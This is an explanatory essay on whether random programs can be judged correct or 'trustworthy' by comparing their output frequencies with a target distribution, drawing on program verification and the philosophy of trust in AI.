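# Judging non-deterministic programs by how often they give each output

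## What correctness means and why random programs strain it

In computer science, a program is correct when it meets its specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do. In the simplest case, the specification fixes one right output for every input, so anyone can check an output against it. Programs that make random choices do not always fit this picture. A program that simulates the throw of a die should give different outputs when run repeatedly, and none of the six faces is the right one. Genco and Primiero (2023), in *A Typed λ-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs*, call a program trustworthy when the frequencies of its outputs agree with a probability distribution that models its expected behaviour. They present trust in this sense as a generalisation of correctness. Correctness already covers more than the simplest case, which affects how much it needs generalising.

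### Specification and correctness

Sorting is the usual textbook example. The specification for sorting a list of numbers requires the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times, and to put them in ascending order. For the input 3, 1, 2, only the output 1, 2, 3 meets both requirements. The output 1, 2 is missing a number, and 3, 1, 2 is out of order. A sorting program is correct if it meets both requirements on every list, so one bad output on one list makes it incorrect.

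A description of a program could contain the same words as a specification, but people correct a description when it does not fit the program, whereas they correct the program when it does not fit its specification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, the philosopher Turner calls this "correctness jurisdiction". He grants that it is an idealisation, since people do revise specifications that cost too much to meet or that fail to express what the users wanted. A program can also meet a badly chosen specification perfectly and be of no use to anyone. This will also be true when the specification is a probability distribution, because somebody has to choose the distribution and may choose badly.

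Programmers establish correctness by mathematical proof or by testing, which means running the program and checking its outputs. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970, testing can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none, because testers try only some of the possible inputs. If the program is deterministic, each test at least shows whether it is correct on that input. A single test can't establish this for a non-deterministic program, which may give a different output the next time it runs on the same input.

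The formal definition of correctness is more liberal than the sorting example, because it allows more than one permitted output per input. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) treats a specification as a relation R, a set of pairs that each join an input to a permitted output. A deterministic program P is also a set of pairs, joining each input to the output P gives. P is correct with respect to R when, for every input to which R assigns at least one permitted output, P finishes and gives a permitted one. In symbols, dom(R ∩ P) = dom(R), where dom is the set of inputs that occur in a relation. One of the paper's examples uses two variables, x and y, and requires only that x end up as the sum of their initial values. A program that counts y down to zero while counting x up is correct, and so is one that adds y to x and leaves y unchanged.

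### Why outputs vary

Open choices of this kind are one reason programs with the same specification differ in their outputs. If an office sorts its customer records by surname, the specification may not settle which of two Smiths comes first. If one program keeps them in their original order and another reverses them, both are correct. Each program may still give the same output every time it sorts the same records. Diallo and colleagues add that an analyst may model a deterministic program as non-deterministic because its detailed behaviour is unknown or does not matter for the analyst's purpose.

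Some programs make random choices deliberately. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, do this as they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain the random step in *The Token Not Taken*. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose there are only four tokens, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These probabilities divide the interval from 0 to 1 into four stretches of matching length. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.45 lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so it selects the third token. A non-deterministic program whose possible outputs have definite probabilities, as here, is called a probabilistic program.

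Outputs can also vary unintentionally. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Code in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article by the AI company Thinking Machines, adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different sums.

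Engineers disagree about what changes the order of additions when a language model runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes the variation to rounding together with non-deterministic low-level routines. In a common version of this explanation, many processor cores work in parallel and whichever finishes first adds its share first. Thinking Machines reject that version for the ordinary running of a language model. They repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got bit-for-bit identical results. They attribute the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, the size of the group depends on traffic, and that size affects the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the graphics processors,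 led to significantly different responses from the same model, which fits this account at least in part.

If Thinking Machines are right, the server is deterministic given all the requests it is handling at the time, but not for any one user, whose input does not include the other users' requests. Whether a program is non-deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input.

### What a random seed fixes

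The random numbers in most software are pseudo-random. A deterministic algorithm, the generator, turns a starting value called the seed into a long sequence of numbers that behave, for practical purposes, like random draws. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal express the consequence in two formulas, simplified here as Y ~ D(P) and Y = D(P, R). In the first, the output Y is a random draw from the probabilities P by the procedure D. In the second, the generator's state R is also fixed, so Y is an ordinary function of its inputs, provided that the model, the text it receives and the numerical environment stay the same too.

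A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, which helps a programmer reproduce a failure, but it doesn't affect batch sizes or stop a web page or database that the program consults from changing between runs. Turning off random choice altogether does not guarantee identical outputs either. A language model's *temperature* controls how freely it departs from its most probable token, and at temperature zero the software always takes that token. *Beyond Reproducibility* notes that outputs can still differ at temperature zero, even with fixed seeds.

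Fixing the seed does not supply a standard of correctness either. A simulated die restarted with the same seed before every throw will show the same face each time, say a four. That does not make four the right answer, because a different seed would have produced a two. Fixing the seed only moves the chance from the run to the choice of seed, so observing how often the program gives each face requires running it with different seeds.

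### One right answer, many acceptable answers, or a required distribution

A program may make random choices whether or not its task has a right answer. *The Equivalence of Sampling and Searching* (Aaronson, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of problem in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In a decision problem, the answer is yes or no. In a search problem, any member of a set of solutions will do. In a sampling problem, the outputs have to follow a given probability distribution, at least approximately.

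Deciding whether a number is prime is a decision problem, and one of the most widely used methods for it is random. The Miller–Rabin test takes an odd number n and writes n − 1 as 2ᵉ·d, with d odd. It then picks a random number a from 1 to n − 1, called the base, and computes aᵈ. The number n passes if aᵈ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, or if squaring aᵈ between 0 and e − 1 times gives a number that leaves remainder n − 1. Every prime passes with every base, so failure proves that n is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but passing doesn't prove that n is prime. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 90 is 2 × 45, so there is only one remainder to check. With base 2, 2⁴⁵ leaves remainder 57, and 91 fails. With base 10, 10⁴⁵ leaves remainder 90, and 91 passes. It passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases, or one in five.

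Repetition makes such errors rare. Massimo and Paterson (2020) explain in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* that a composite number passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ if each round uses a fresh random base. They proposed 64 rounds, which lowers the bound to 2⁻¹²⁸, and the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, adopted the proposal. The bound limits how often the program may be wrong, but it doesn't change what counts as a correct output. The number 91 is composite, so a run that reports it as prime is wrong, just as a sorting program is wrong if it returns 3, 1, 2.

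The limit holds only if the bases really vary. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) found in *Prime and Prejudice* that the arithmetic library GNU GMP started its random number generator in the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number under test. They constructed a composite number that passed 15 rounds on every attempt, although the documented chance of passing was 4⁻¹⁵. Because of the fixed seed, the test was wrong every time on some composites, rather than having a tiny chance of error on any composite.

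A search problem can have several right answers, but each run is still either right or wrong. Diallo and colleagues specify one such problem: given n, find whole numbers x and y such that n = x² − y² and 0 ≤ y ≤ x. For n = 15, both x = 4, y = 1 and x = 8, y = 7 are correct. A program that picks one of these pairs at random is correct on every run, and so is a program that always returns the first pair. The specification does not restrict how often each pair appears.

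The simulated die is a sampling problem, and its correctness cannot be judged from a single run. Its specification requires each face to have probability 1/6. If we restated this as a set of acceptable outputs, the set would have to include all six faces, since a fair die can show any of them. But a program that prints four on every run would then always give an acceptable output, so no such set can accept the fair die and reject the constant program. A single run can still expose a fault, for instance by printing seven, but it cannot show that a program is correct, because the fair die and the constant program can both print four. Aaronson remarks that for sampling problems it makes no sense even to talk about deterministic algorithms.

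His main theorem is consistent with this, even though it matches every sampling problem with a search problem of essentially equivalent difficulty. In the simplest case, where all members of a set should be equally likely, the matching search problem is to produce a long list of members that has no description much shorter than the list itself. A program can hardly do that except by drawing the members at random. The search problem does have acceptable answers, but each one is a whole series of draws. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical check, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description in general.

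Genco and Primiero write that a typical probabilistic program cannot be said to compute *the* correct result. That is too broad if it is meant to include programs like the Miller–Rabin primality test. Their example is an image classifier that labels most of a random collection of pictures as a golden baroque staircase. It seems closer to primality testing than to the die, because each picture either shows such a staircase or does not. The odd frequencies result from many individual errors, though they do let one notice the fault without checking the pictures one by one. The need for a new notion of correctness is clearest where the specification fixes the distribution itself.

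### Comparing frequencies with probabilities

A probability distribution assigns each possible output a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The *target distribution* gives the probability that each output is expected or required to have. For a fair die, this is 1/6, or about 0.167, for each face. The *observed frequency* of an output is the share of a finite number of runs that gave it. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the probabilities in the others, observed frequencies tend towards the program's actual probabilities as the number of runs grows. Suppose 60 throws of a die turn out as follows.

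| Face | Times thrown | Observed frequency | Gap from 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.183 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.150 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.117 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.217 | 0.050 |

No face came up exactly ten times, but that is no evidence against the die, because a fair die shows every face exactly ten times in only about one series of 60 throws in 13,000. Judging the die therefore requires a measure of the distance between the frequencies and the target, and a *tolerance*, written ε, which is the largest distance that still counts as a match.

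Genco and Primiero measure the distance by the largest gap for any single output, which here is 0.05. They call it the total variation distance, but in probability theory that name normally means the largest gap for any *set* of outputs. The even faces together came up 36 times out of 60, a frequency of 0.6 where the target is 0.5, and no other set has a larger gap, so the standard distance is 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.07, the die would pass by their measure and fail by the standard one. The two measures can differ much more when there are many possible outputs. If a program should give each of 100 outputs equally often but gives 50 of them twice as often as it should and the rest never, the largest single gap is only 0.01, while the standard distance is 0.5.

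By either measure, a single throw of a fair die cannot come close to the target. Whichever face lands on top has an observed frequency of 1, which is 5/6 too high. Only a series of runs can match the target, and the definition is based on this idea. A program has *frequency-based trustworthiness*, with respect to a target distribution and a tolerance ε, when the distance between the observed frequencies of its outputs and the target distribution is at most ε. The definition uses the word trust because a user may rely on such a program without knowing its next output. Since the observed frequencies come from a finite number of runs, the same program can meet the condition in one series and miss it in the next.

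## The argument that trust generalises correctness

Genco and Primiero begin their argument by noting that a probabilistic program has no single correct result. People still have strong expectations about how often it should give each output, and the program can meet these expectations or fail to. Nobody can say which face a simulated die will show next, but anyone would suspect a fault if half of a long series of throws were sixes.

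The word *trust* comes from a comparison with people, whom we can trust to act as we expect without knowing exactly what they will do. We may not know what a program will do because it makes random choices, and sometimes also because it is opaque, so users may not know how it works. Genco and Primiero ask how a program can be trustworthy if nobody knows how its runs will turn out, and they answer that it must have met our expectations enough times. The definition of frequency-based trustworthiness is this answer with a target distribution representing our expectations and a series of runs representing our experience of the program.

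The comparison explains the name more than it supports the criterion. Someone who thinks that we can trust only people could still judge a simulated die by its frequencies. Genco and Primiero rely little on the comparison. They regard the definition of trust as unsettled, particularly where the trusted party is not sentient, so they confine themselves to trustworthiness, the property that makes something worth trusting. They look for it in objective features of a program's behaviour that give people a reasonable ground for relying on the program for a given task. They then use the two words interchangeably for brevity, so their claim that trust generalises correctness is about trustworthiness. The claim is more plausible in that form, because correctness is also a property of a program, one it can have even if nobody relies on it.

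### The limit case

If trust generalises correctness, correctness should be a special case of trust. Correctness in its simplest form requires one right output. This corresponds to a target distribution that gives that output probability 1, with the tolerance set to 0.

Suppose a sorting program receives the input 3, 1, 2, and the target assigns probability 1 to the output 1, 2, 3. If all n runs return 1, 2, 3, the observed frequency of that output is 1, its distance from the target is 0, and the program passes. If even one run returns something else, the frequency is at most 1 − 1/n and the program fails. This is the same as requiring the program to pass n tests on one input.

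Correctness requires more because it covers every input. A program that ignores its input and always prints 1, 2, 3 passes this check every time but gets almost every other list wrong. Repeating the check on a deterministic program adds nothing, since every run returns the same output as the first. A program that makes random choices may pass by luck. For example, one that gives the right output in 99% of runs has about an 82% chance of being right in all 20 runs of a series.

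Closing the gap by requiring a pass on every input could take infinitely many checks. In the Trust? calculus, the formal language Genco and Primiero built around their proposal, a check applies to a program that already has its input, so a sorting program would need a separate check for every possible list. Choosing inputs at random, as in their image classifier example, makes the sample more varied but still leaves most inputs untried.

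The limit case works better for tasks that have several right answers. Genco and Primiero let a target group outputs, as when they test whether a die shows an even face half the time. If a target groups all the acceptable outputs and gives the group probability 1, a program passes when every run gave an acceptable output. This is again a series of successful tests, so the proposal generalises testing rather than correctness. It compares the frequencies of many outputs with a standard, where ordinary testing compares each output.

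Diallo and colleagues grade correctness without counting runs. They call one program more correct than another, with respect to a specification, if it meets two conditions. It must be able to give a permitted output on every input where the other can, and on those inputs it must give no wrong output that the other could not also give. Their definition applies to non-deterministic programs, but it depends only on which outputs are possible. The Miller–Rabin primality test wrongly passes 91 as prime one time in five with a single round and almost never with 64 rounds. Since both versions can give either answer, they rank equally on this input. A generalisation for random programs has to include probabilities, and the remaining disagreement is over whether to look for them in the runs or in the program.

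### Correctness as a matter of the program's probabilities

On a rival view, a random program is correct when its output probabilities match the target distribution on every input, whether or not anyone has run it. Proof establishes correctness, and the trust people gain from watching the program run is only evidence for it. On this view, correctness does not change from one series of runs to the next. By contrast, a fair coin tossed twice, with a tolerance of 0, passes the frequency check in half of all series and fails in the other half, although the coin never changes. The rival view also gives the expected result in the limit case. If the target gives the right output probability 1 on every input, a matching program must also give that output with probability 1.

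The mathematics for such proofs goes back to the computer scientist Dexter Kozen. Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen (2020), in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, describe a program as an operation that transforms one probability distribution over the computer's memory states into another. A known starting state is represented by a point mass, the distribution that gives that state probability 1. A deterministic program is a probabilistic program that makes no random choices. One can then ask how probable it is that a condition holds at the end, rather than whether it always holds.

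In the notation of *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026), a biased coin takes one line:

`{x := H} [2/3] {x := T}`

The program sets x to H (heads) with probability 2/3 and to T (tails) otherwise. Read forwards, it maps any starting state to a distribution with probability 2/3 on H and 1/3 on T.

One can also reason backwards from the result. Dijkstra had devised a method for programs without random choices. It starts from a condition one wants at the end and works out the weakest condition at the start that guarantees it. Kozen replaced the conditions with numbers, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The computer scientists Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan later extended his system and, according to *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020), coined the term *expectation* for functions that assign a number to each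 memory state. For a program C and an expectation X, the *weakest pre-expectation* wp(C, X) is the average value that X will have after C has run, worked out for each starting state. Kozen's rule for a random choice between programs A and B is

wp({A} [p] {B}, X) = p · wp(A, X) + (1 − p) · wp(B, X).

To find the probability of heads, let X be 1 if x is H and 0 otherwise. X is 1 after the first branch and 0 after the second, so the rule gives 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 = 2/3. The calculation doesn't require running the program and holds for every starting value of x. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (McIver and Morgan, 2020) explains that if a program contains no random choice, the result is 1 where the program guarantees the condition and 0 where it does not. The new calculus therefore includes Dijkstra's as a special case, a relation that the frequency check lacks.

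The main example in McIver and Morgan's paper shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Their program takes any number p from 0 to 1 and returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, using only fair coin tosses for randomness. It sets x to p, then tosses the coin repeatedly until x is 0 or 1. Each toss changes x to either 0 or 2x if x is at most 1/2, and to either 2x − 1 or 1 if x is larger. For p = 2/3, the first toss changes x to 1/3 or 1. If x is now 1/3, the next toss changes it to 0 or back to 2/3.

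In every round the two candidates average x, so the expected value of x remains p. At least one candidate is 0 or 1, so each round ends the program with a probability of at least 1/2, and the probability that it runs for ever is zero. When the program stops, x is 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability that it is 1. That probability is therefore p. A tester who ran the program a million times with p = 2/3 would still have to test p = 0.1 separately.

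Proofs of this kind can also allow leeway. McIver and Morgan describe a "capricious coin" that must show each side with a probability of at least 1/3. Heads may then have any probability from 1/3 to 2/3, as with a target of 1/2 and a tolerance of 1/6, but the limits apply to probabilities, not observed frequencies. Their calculus uses the worst case wherever a specification leaves a choice open. Suppose one coin shows heads with probability p and an unknown process sets a second coin. If the process acts after the toss, the guaranteed probability that the coins match is 0, because the process could always set the opposite side. If it acts before the toss, the guaranteed probability is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Past frequencies provide no such guarantee, since the process may change its behaviour.

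Genco and Primiero also calculate exact probabilities. For a program whose text they know, they draw a tree of all its possible runs, multiply the probabilities along each branch and add up the branches that end in the same output. One of their programs reaches heads by three branches, with probabilities 1/8, 1/4 and 1/8, and tails by two, with probabilities 3/8 and 1/8. It is therefore a fair coin, though this is hard to see from its text. They also prove that, as the number of runs grows, the chance of passing their check approaches 1 for a program whose exact probabilities equal the target. This theorem assumes that a good check should detect the program's own distribution, as the rival view holds.

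### Programs that nobody can inspect

All these proofs require the program's text, which users of a black-box program do not have. The frequency check needs only outputs, so Genco and Primiero recommend it for opaque programs, but they left the formal treatment of such programs for later work. *A Strongly Normalising System of Dependent Types* (Genco, 2026) represents an opaque program by an *oracle*, a symbol whose outputs come from an outside function instead of the calculus's own rules. The function may depend on the whole surrounding program, so an oracle can give different outputs in different places, as if it were learning. Genco then defines trustworthiness for programs in the calculus with oracles.

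Evidence about a black-box program has to come mostly from its runs, but this does not show that correctness consists in that evidence. Deterministic programs can be black boxes too. Someone who sends lists to a remote sorting service can only test it, but the service is incorrect if it would mishandle a list that nobody has sent. Similarly, a black-box die may be biased even if its first 60 throws happened to match the target.

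Proofs also have a weakness, however, because they rely on assumptions about randomness that may not hold in practice. Runs can help detect when they don't. McIver and Morgan's program returns 1 with probability p only if its coin is fair. Dahlqvist and colleagues note that programs usually assume a source of independent random numbers with a known distribution, while in practice pseudo-random generators only approximate one. The mathematics of the primality test in GNU GMP was sound, but the test used the same supposedly random bases whenever it checked the same number. A proof that assumed the bases were random would have missed this fault, whereas repeated runs on a composite number that always passed could have exposed it. Counting the outputs of an installed program tests its code, random source and hardware together.

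### What counts as a malfunction

One bad output from a sorting program proves that the program is faulty. One output from a random program can prove this too if the target rules that output out, such as a seven from a die, but a merely improbable output cannot. Even a fair die shows ten sixes in a row about once in 60 million series of ten throws. McIver and Morgan conclude that ordinary testing of random programs cannot even reveal faults, the one thing Dijkstra thought testing was good for, because correct programs are almost certain to produce odd runs too. This is slightly overstated, since an impossible output does reveal a fault, but they are right about the usual case. They add that even when many runs and careful statistics give evidence of a fault, it is hard to tell what to change in the code.

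Primiero had worked on computational error before the proposal about trust. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify the ways computing systems can go wrong and argue that malfunction, as philosophers use the word for artefacts, is only one of them. They separate errors of design, which are the producer's responsibility, from errors of functioning, such as a processor overheating because its cooling fan has stopped. Neither category covers a fair die that gives ten sixes.

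A later paper, *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015), comes closer to the idea of an expected frequency. There, an individual artefact *dysfunctions* when it is less reliable or effective than one justifiably expects for its type. An anti-aircraft missile can miss without being defective. A cheap dart gun works properly if it hits the target as often as other guns of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions, even though it usually starts the car, because it fails more often than normal motors of its type. Judging a simulated die by its frequencies follows the same pattern, since an unexpected six, like a missed shot, does not by itself make the die defective.

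Yet Floridi and colleagues deny that a copy of a program can dysfunction. All copies carry out the same instructions, so none can be less reliable than the rest unless the hardware or another program, such as the compiler, is at fault. If a programmer means to multiply x and y but writes x + y, every copy adds correctly, and the mistake is in the design. By this reasoning, a simulated die that favours sixes because of a mistyped probability does not malfunction either. If the bias comes from a broken hardware source of random numbers, only the hardware malfunctions. The distance between the observed and target frequencies does not by itself show whether the design, the hardware or chance is responsible.

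It also follows from their argument that we can't judge a program as we judge a dart gun, by comparing it with others of its type. A simulated die with a mistyped probability has the same bias in every copy, so it would match the other copies. The target distribution has to come from somewhere else, such as a specification.

Some faults do not affect the outputs. Floridi and colleagues use the term *misfunction* for cases where an artefact does its job but also causes avoidable harm. They describe a 2008 update to the game EVE Online that used the same file name as an operating system's start-up file and left several thousand computers unable to start. They trace this fault to the design as well. A check on output frequencies would miss such harm unless someone had decided to count it as an output.

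The claim that software cannot malfunction remains disputed. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that it rests on two presuppositions about software and its makers, one of which they call "complete control". They add that the claim would give software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts have. Complete control is an especially strong assumption for a program like an image classifier, whose makers do not specify the probability of each label themselves. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) wants philosophers to explain the various phenomena that people misleadingly call miscomputation, instead of looking for miscomputation in the abstract. This view has some merit for random programs, because a mistyped probability and a broken random source need different repairs, and an unlucky series of outputs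 needs none.

### Who sets the target distribution

Floridi and colleagues define dysfunction by what one *justifiably* expects, but they postpone fully analysing that notion. Genco and Primiero leave a similar gap, because in their calculus the user freely chooses the target distribution and the tolerance, and nothing in the program's structure determines either. They therefore speak of trust that a program computes its outputs according to a given distribution, not of trust in the program as such. Without a named target, calling a program trustworthy would be empty, since every probabilistic program matches one target, its own distribution. With a tolerance of 1, the largest possible distance, every program passes for every target.

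"Expected behaviour" can mean what people predict or what they require. Someone who has played for years with a simulated die that shows a six in a quarter of all throws can predict its frequencies well, but this experience doesn't show what the frequencies should be. The die is trustworthy if the target is the player's prediction, but not if the target is 1/6 for each face.

For some programs, the target frequency of each output depends on facts. A program that simulates the weather at an airport should produce rainy days about as often as they occur there, and anyone who doubts the target can check the weather records. If the records turn out to be wrong, the target has to change too.

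Other targets are norms. Suppose a city uses a computer lottery to assign school places. It could give all applicants the same chance, or it could double the chance for children with a sibling at the school. Each rule yields an exact target distribution. A proof can show whether the program follows the rule, and enough runs can provide good evidence, but neither can show which rule is fair. Choosing the tolerance is a similar decision. If each child should have a 2% chance of a place, a gap of one percentage point could halve that chance.

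Floridi and colleagues hold that an artefact's specification and design set the standard for its behaviour. They also trace malfunction to gaps between the function the designer intended and the purpose the user sees in the artefact. The lottery's designer and the parents may disagree in this way about what the program is for. The paper mentions several accounts of how specifications acquire their normative role. On one account, a description of what the artefact does becomes a statement of what it should do. This is risky when the description consists of measured frequencies. If the lottery program has a fault that favours families who applied early, and its developers take their target from its past results, the faulty program will pass and a corrected version may fail.

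## Whether a program without a mind can be trusted

A program that passes the frequency check has behaved as expected over a series of runs. Many philosophers would accept this as evidence that the program is reliable but would refuse to call it trustworthy, because they think that only people, or groups of people, can deserve trust. They usually start from Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). On her account, trusting people means relying on their good will towards us. We can also rely on people's habits, on their fear of punishment or on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits without trusting them.

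The difference between reliance and trust shows when something goes wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but Baier thinks he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. A friend who reveals our secret does betray us, because we were counting on the friend's good will.

Kant's neighbours had roughly the evidence that the frequency check uses, a long series of observations that matched their expectations. On Baier's account, no number of matching runs can turn reliance on a simulated die into trust, because the die has no good will to rely on.

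Baier also allows for the unpredictability behind Genco and Primiero's comparison with people, but she explains it differently. She analyses trust as giving another person some of the care of something one values, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter, for example, makes many decisions that the parents haven't spelled out, but one who repaints the nursery purple goes beyond what they entrusted to him, however well he means. A random program is also unpredictable, but its next output depends on chance rather than on any judgement about what the user needs.

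The claim that trust generalises correctness faces a further complication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust points out that we would not need to trust people if something guaranteed that they would do what we rely on them to do. Similarly, if a proof guarantees that a sorting program is right on every input, its user has little need to trust it. The need for trust therefore disappears in the limit case, where trust was supposed to coincide with correctness. Genco and Primiero can avoid this problem by claiming only that trustworthiness generalises correctness, since a proved program still deserves reliance even if relying on it involves no risk.

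*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what that factor is. Karen Jones says it is the expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. Katherine Hawley says it is a commitment the other person has made. Onora O'Neill objects to Baier's appeal to good will, because a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any. Most of the proposed factors still require someone who can care, promise or accept a duty, so checking how often a program gives each output would at best establish that we can rely on it.

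### The case for speaking only of reliance

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies these ideas to AI systems built for limited tasks. He argues against a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan lists five features of trust. Someone who trusts is confident that the other party will do a certain thing, believes it competent to do so, is vulnerable to its actions, and may feel betrayed if it fails. The fifth feature is an expectation about motive, that the other party will act out of good will or because it ought to.

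Ryan argues that AI can have the first three features but not the last two, because it feels nothing for its users and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. AI does satisfy a "rational" account of trust, which requires only a prediction from past behaviour, but he argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust. His main example, taken from the philosopher Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his conduct, and he could disappoint them, but he could not betray them, because they never trusted him.

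Ryan adds two observations from O'Neill. Competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but we do not expect them all to agree on whether to trust that person. People also sometimes trust those with poor records, as they must when they sign a peace treaty with a former enemy. By both tests, the frequency check measures reliability, because anyone who applies the same target and tolerance to the same runs gets the same answer, and a bad record always counts against the program. Ryan would call a program with matching frequencies reliable, but would consider it a mistake to call it trustworthy.

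The example of the employer matters in practice, however we use the word "trust". He will behave well only as long as he fears the law, so staff who know his motive can foresee when his good conduct might end. They could not foresee this from his past conduct alone. A program has no motives, but how often it gives each output also has causes, and a series of runs may reveal little about when those causes will change.

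Nickel, Franssen and Kroes (2010) are more cautious than Ryan. According to Durán and Pozzi, Nickel and his colleagues object that the rational account cannot explain why people rightly feel betrayed when someone harms them out of malice, or angry when the cause is negligence. They conclude that any usable notion of trustworthy technology would have to differ significantly from the one that fits people. This leaves open whether such a notion is worth having. A simulated die with the right frequencies might count as trustworthy in a weaker sense, as long as nobody infers from the word that the die has obligations or cares about the players.

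Critics also worry about the effects of such an inference. Ryan argues that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer should not be able to escape blame by pointing to the car's autonomy. Durán and Pozzi cite Joanna Bryson's similar warning that malicious actors will blame a program's characteristics for harm they are liable for themselves. These are good reasons to use the word "trustworthy" carefully, but they do not show that the frequency-based notion is confused. Genco and Primiero's definition refers only to outputs, a target and a tolerance, and somebody chose the target and the tolerance.

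The opposite side appeals to ordinary speech. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test in years. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to commentators, argues that if nobody can trust what cannot betray them, all these people are mistaken, and defenders of the theory must explain why. Durán and Pozzi answer that such talk is figurative. We say that we trust a lamp to light up, but we would not demand an apology from it if it failed. This explanation seems fair for lamps. However, neither side's evidence is a strong objection to a technical term with an explicit definition, because its users can say what they mean by it.

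### Trust as a probability

Some accounts of trust were much closer to the frequency check from the start. In *Can We Trust Trust?* (1988), the sociologist Diego Gambetta defines trust as the subjective probability that one agent assigns to another performing a certain action. The first agent makes this estimate before it can monitor the action, and when the action affects what it should do itself. The definition doesn't mention good will, so it extends easily to programs, and observed frequencies are an obvious basis for the estimate.

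A player who trusts a random program that simulates a die gives a six a probability of 1/6 on the next throw, and would become suspicious if that probability were much higher. On Gambetta's definition, the player's trust must be the high probability they give to the die behaving like a fair one over many throws. Frequencies that match a fair die's can raise that probability but are distinct from it, since two people may see the same series of throws and end up with different degrees of trust.

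Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study trust among people and software agents, reply in *Trust Theory* (2010) that a single probability doesn't show what trust consists of, which includes beliefs that the other party is competent and willing and that one depends on it for a goal. Suppose you think two couriers each have a 70% chance of delivering a parcel on time. One knows the city well but may not bother, while the other is keen but often gets lost. A bonus might help with the first and a map with the second. If you have no parcel to send, you can still assign the same probability to each courier without trusting either with anything.

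A matching series of runs mainly supports the belief about competence. No test of the program can establish dependence, because dependence concerns the user's goals. The belief about willingness has no obvious counterpart when the courier is a program. The nearest substitute is perhaps the belief that the program will behave in use as it did in the test, but the test does not guarantee this.

Mariarosaria Taddeo developed a notion of trust, which she calls e-trust, for software agents that deal with one another online. In *Modelling Trust in Artificial Agents* (2010), an agent calculates another agent's trustworthiness from the share of the other agent's past actions that succeeded, and compares the result with a threshold. If the value is high enough, the agent can delegate a task without supervising it. Feelings play no part, so Ryan's objection applies only if one insists on the ordinary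 meaning of "trust". The procedure resembles the frequency check, except that it counts successes, and a single throw of a die is neither a success nor a failure. To apply Taddeo's measure to the die, one would have to treat a series of throws as one action, which succeeds if its frequencies match the target.

A program that fails such a check differs from one that was never checked. Durán and Pozzi note that distrust involves a criticism that a mere lack of trust does not. They neither trust nor distrust a physician to repair a car, because car repair is outside the physician's job. In *The Semantics of Untrustworthiness* (2016), Primiero and Laszlo Kosolosky study how information passes from one agent to another. They treat distrust and mistrust as separate relations and define them by rules for how the receiving agent behaves. Untrustworthiness then requires a response, and is more than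 a lack of trust. For random programs, this suggests three possible verdicts: trust if the frequencies match the target, distrust if they are too far from it, and neither if the program is still untested.

### What a program is supposed to do

None of these probabilistic accounts explains why a program *ought* to behave as people expect. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, tries to explain this without assuming that the program has a mind. He first rejects the suggestion that trust in a machine is really trust in its makers. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. The company's employees do not fire it, and he does not rely on them to. He therefore does not trust them to fire it either, so he must be trusting the car.

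Nickel argues that trusting the car involves thinking that relying on it is worth the risk and believing that one is entitled to its performance. His evidence for the belief in entitlement is the anger people feel at a computer that won't print. A prediction that the computer will probably print allows for it to fail this time, and a failed prediction should puzzle people more than anger them. They must therefore also think that the computer is *supposed* to print. They have some ground for this, because its makers built it to print and because nobody could get through a day in a technological society while demanding proof that every device works. The entitlement is not a legal or moral claim against anyone, although it may help to support one.

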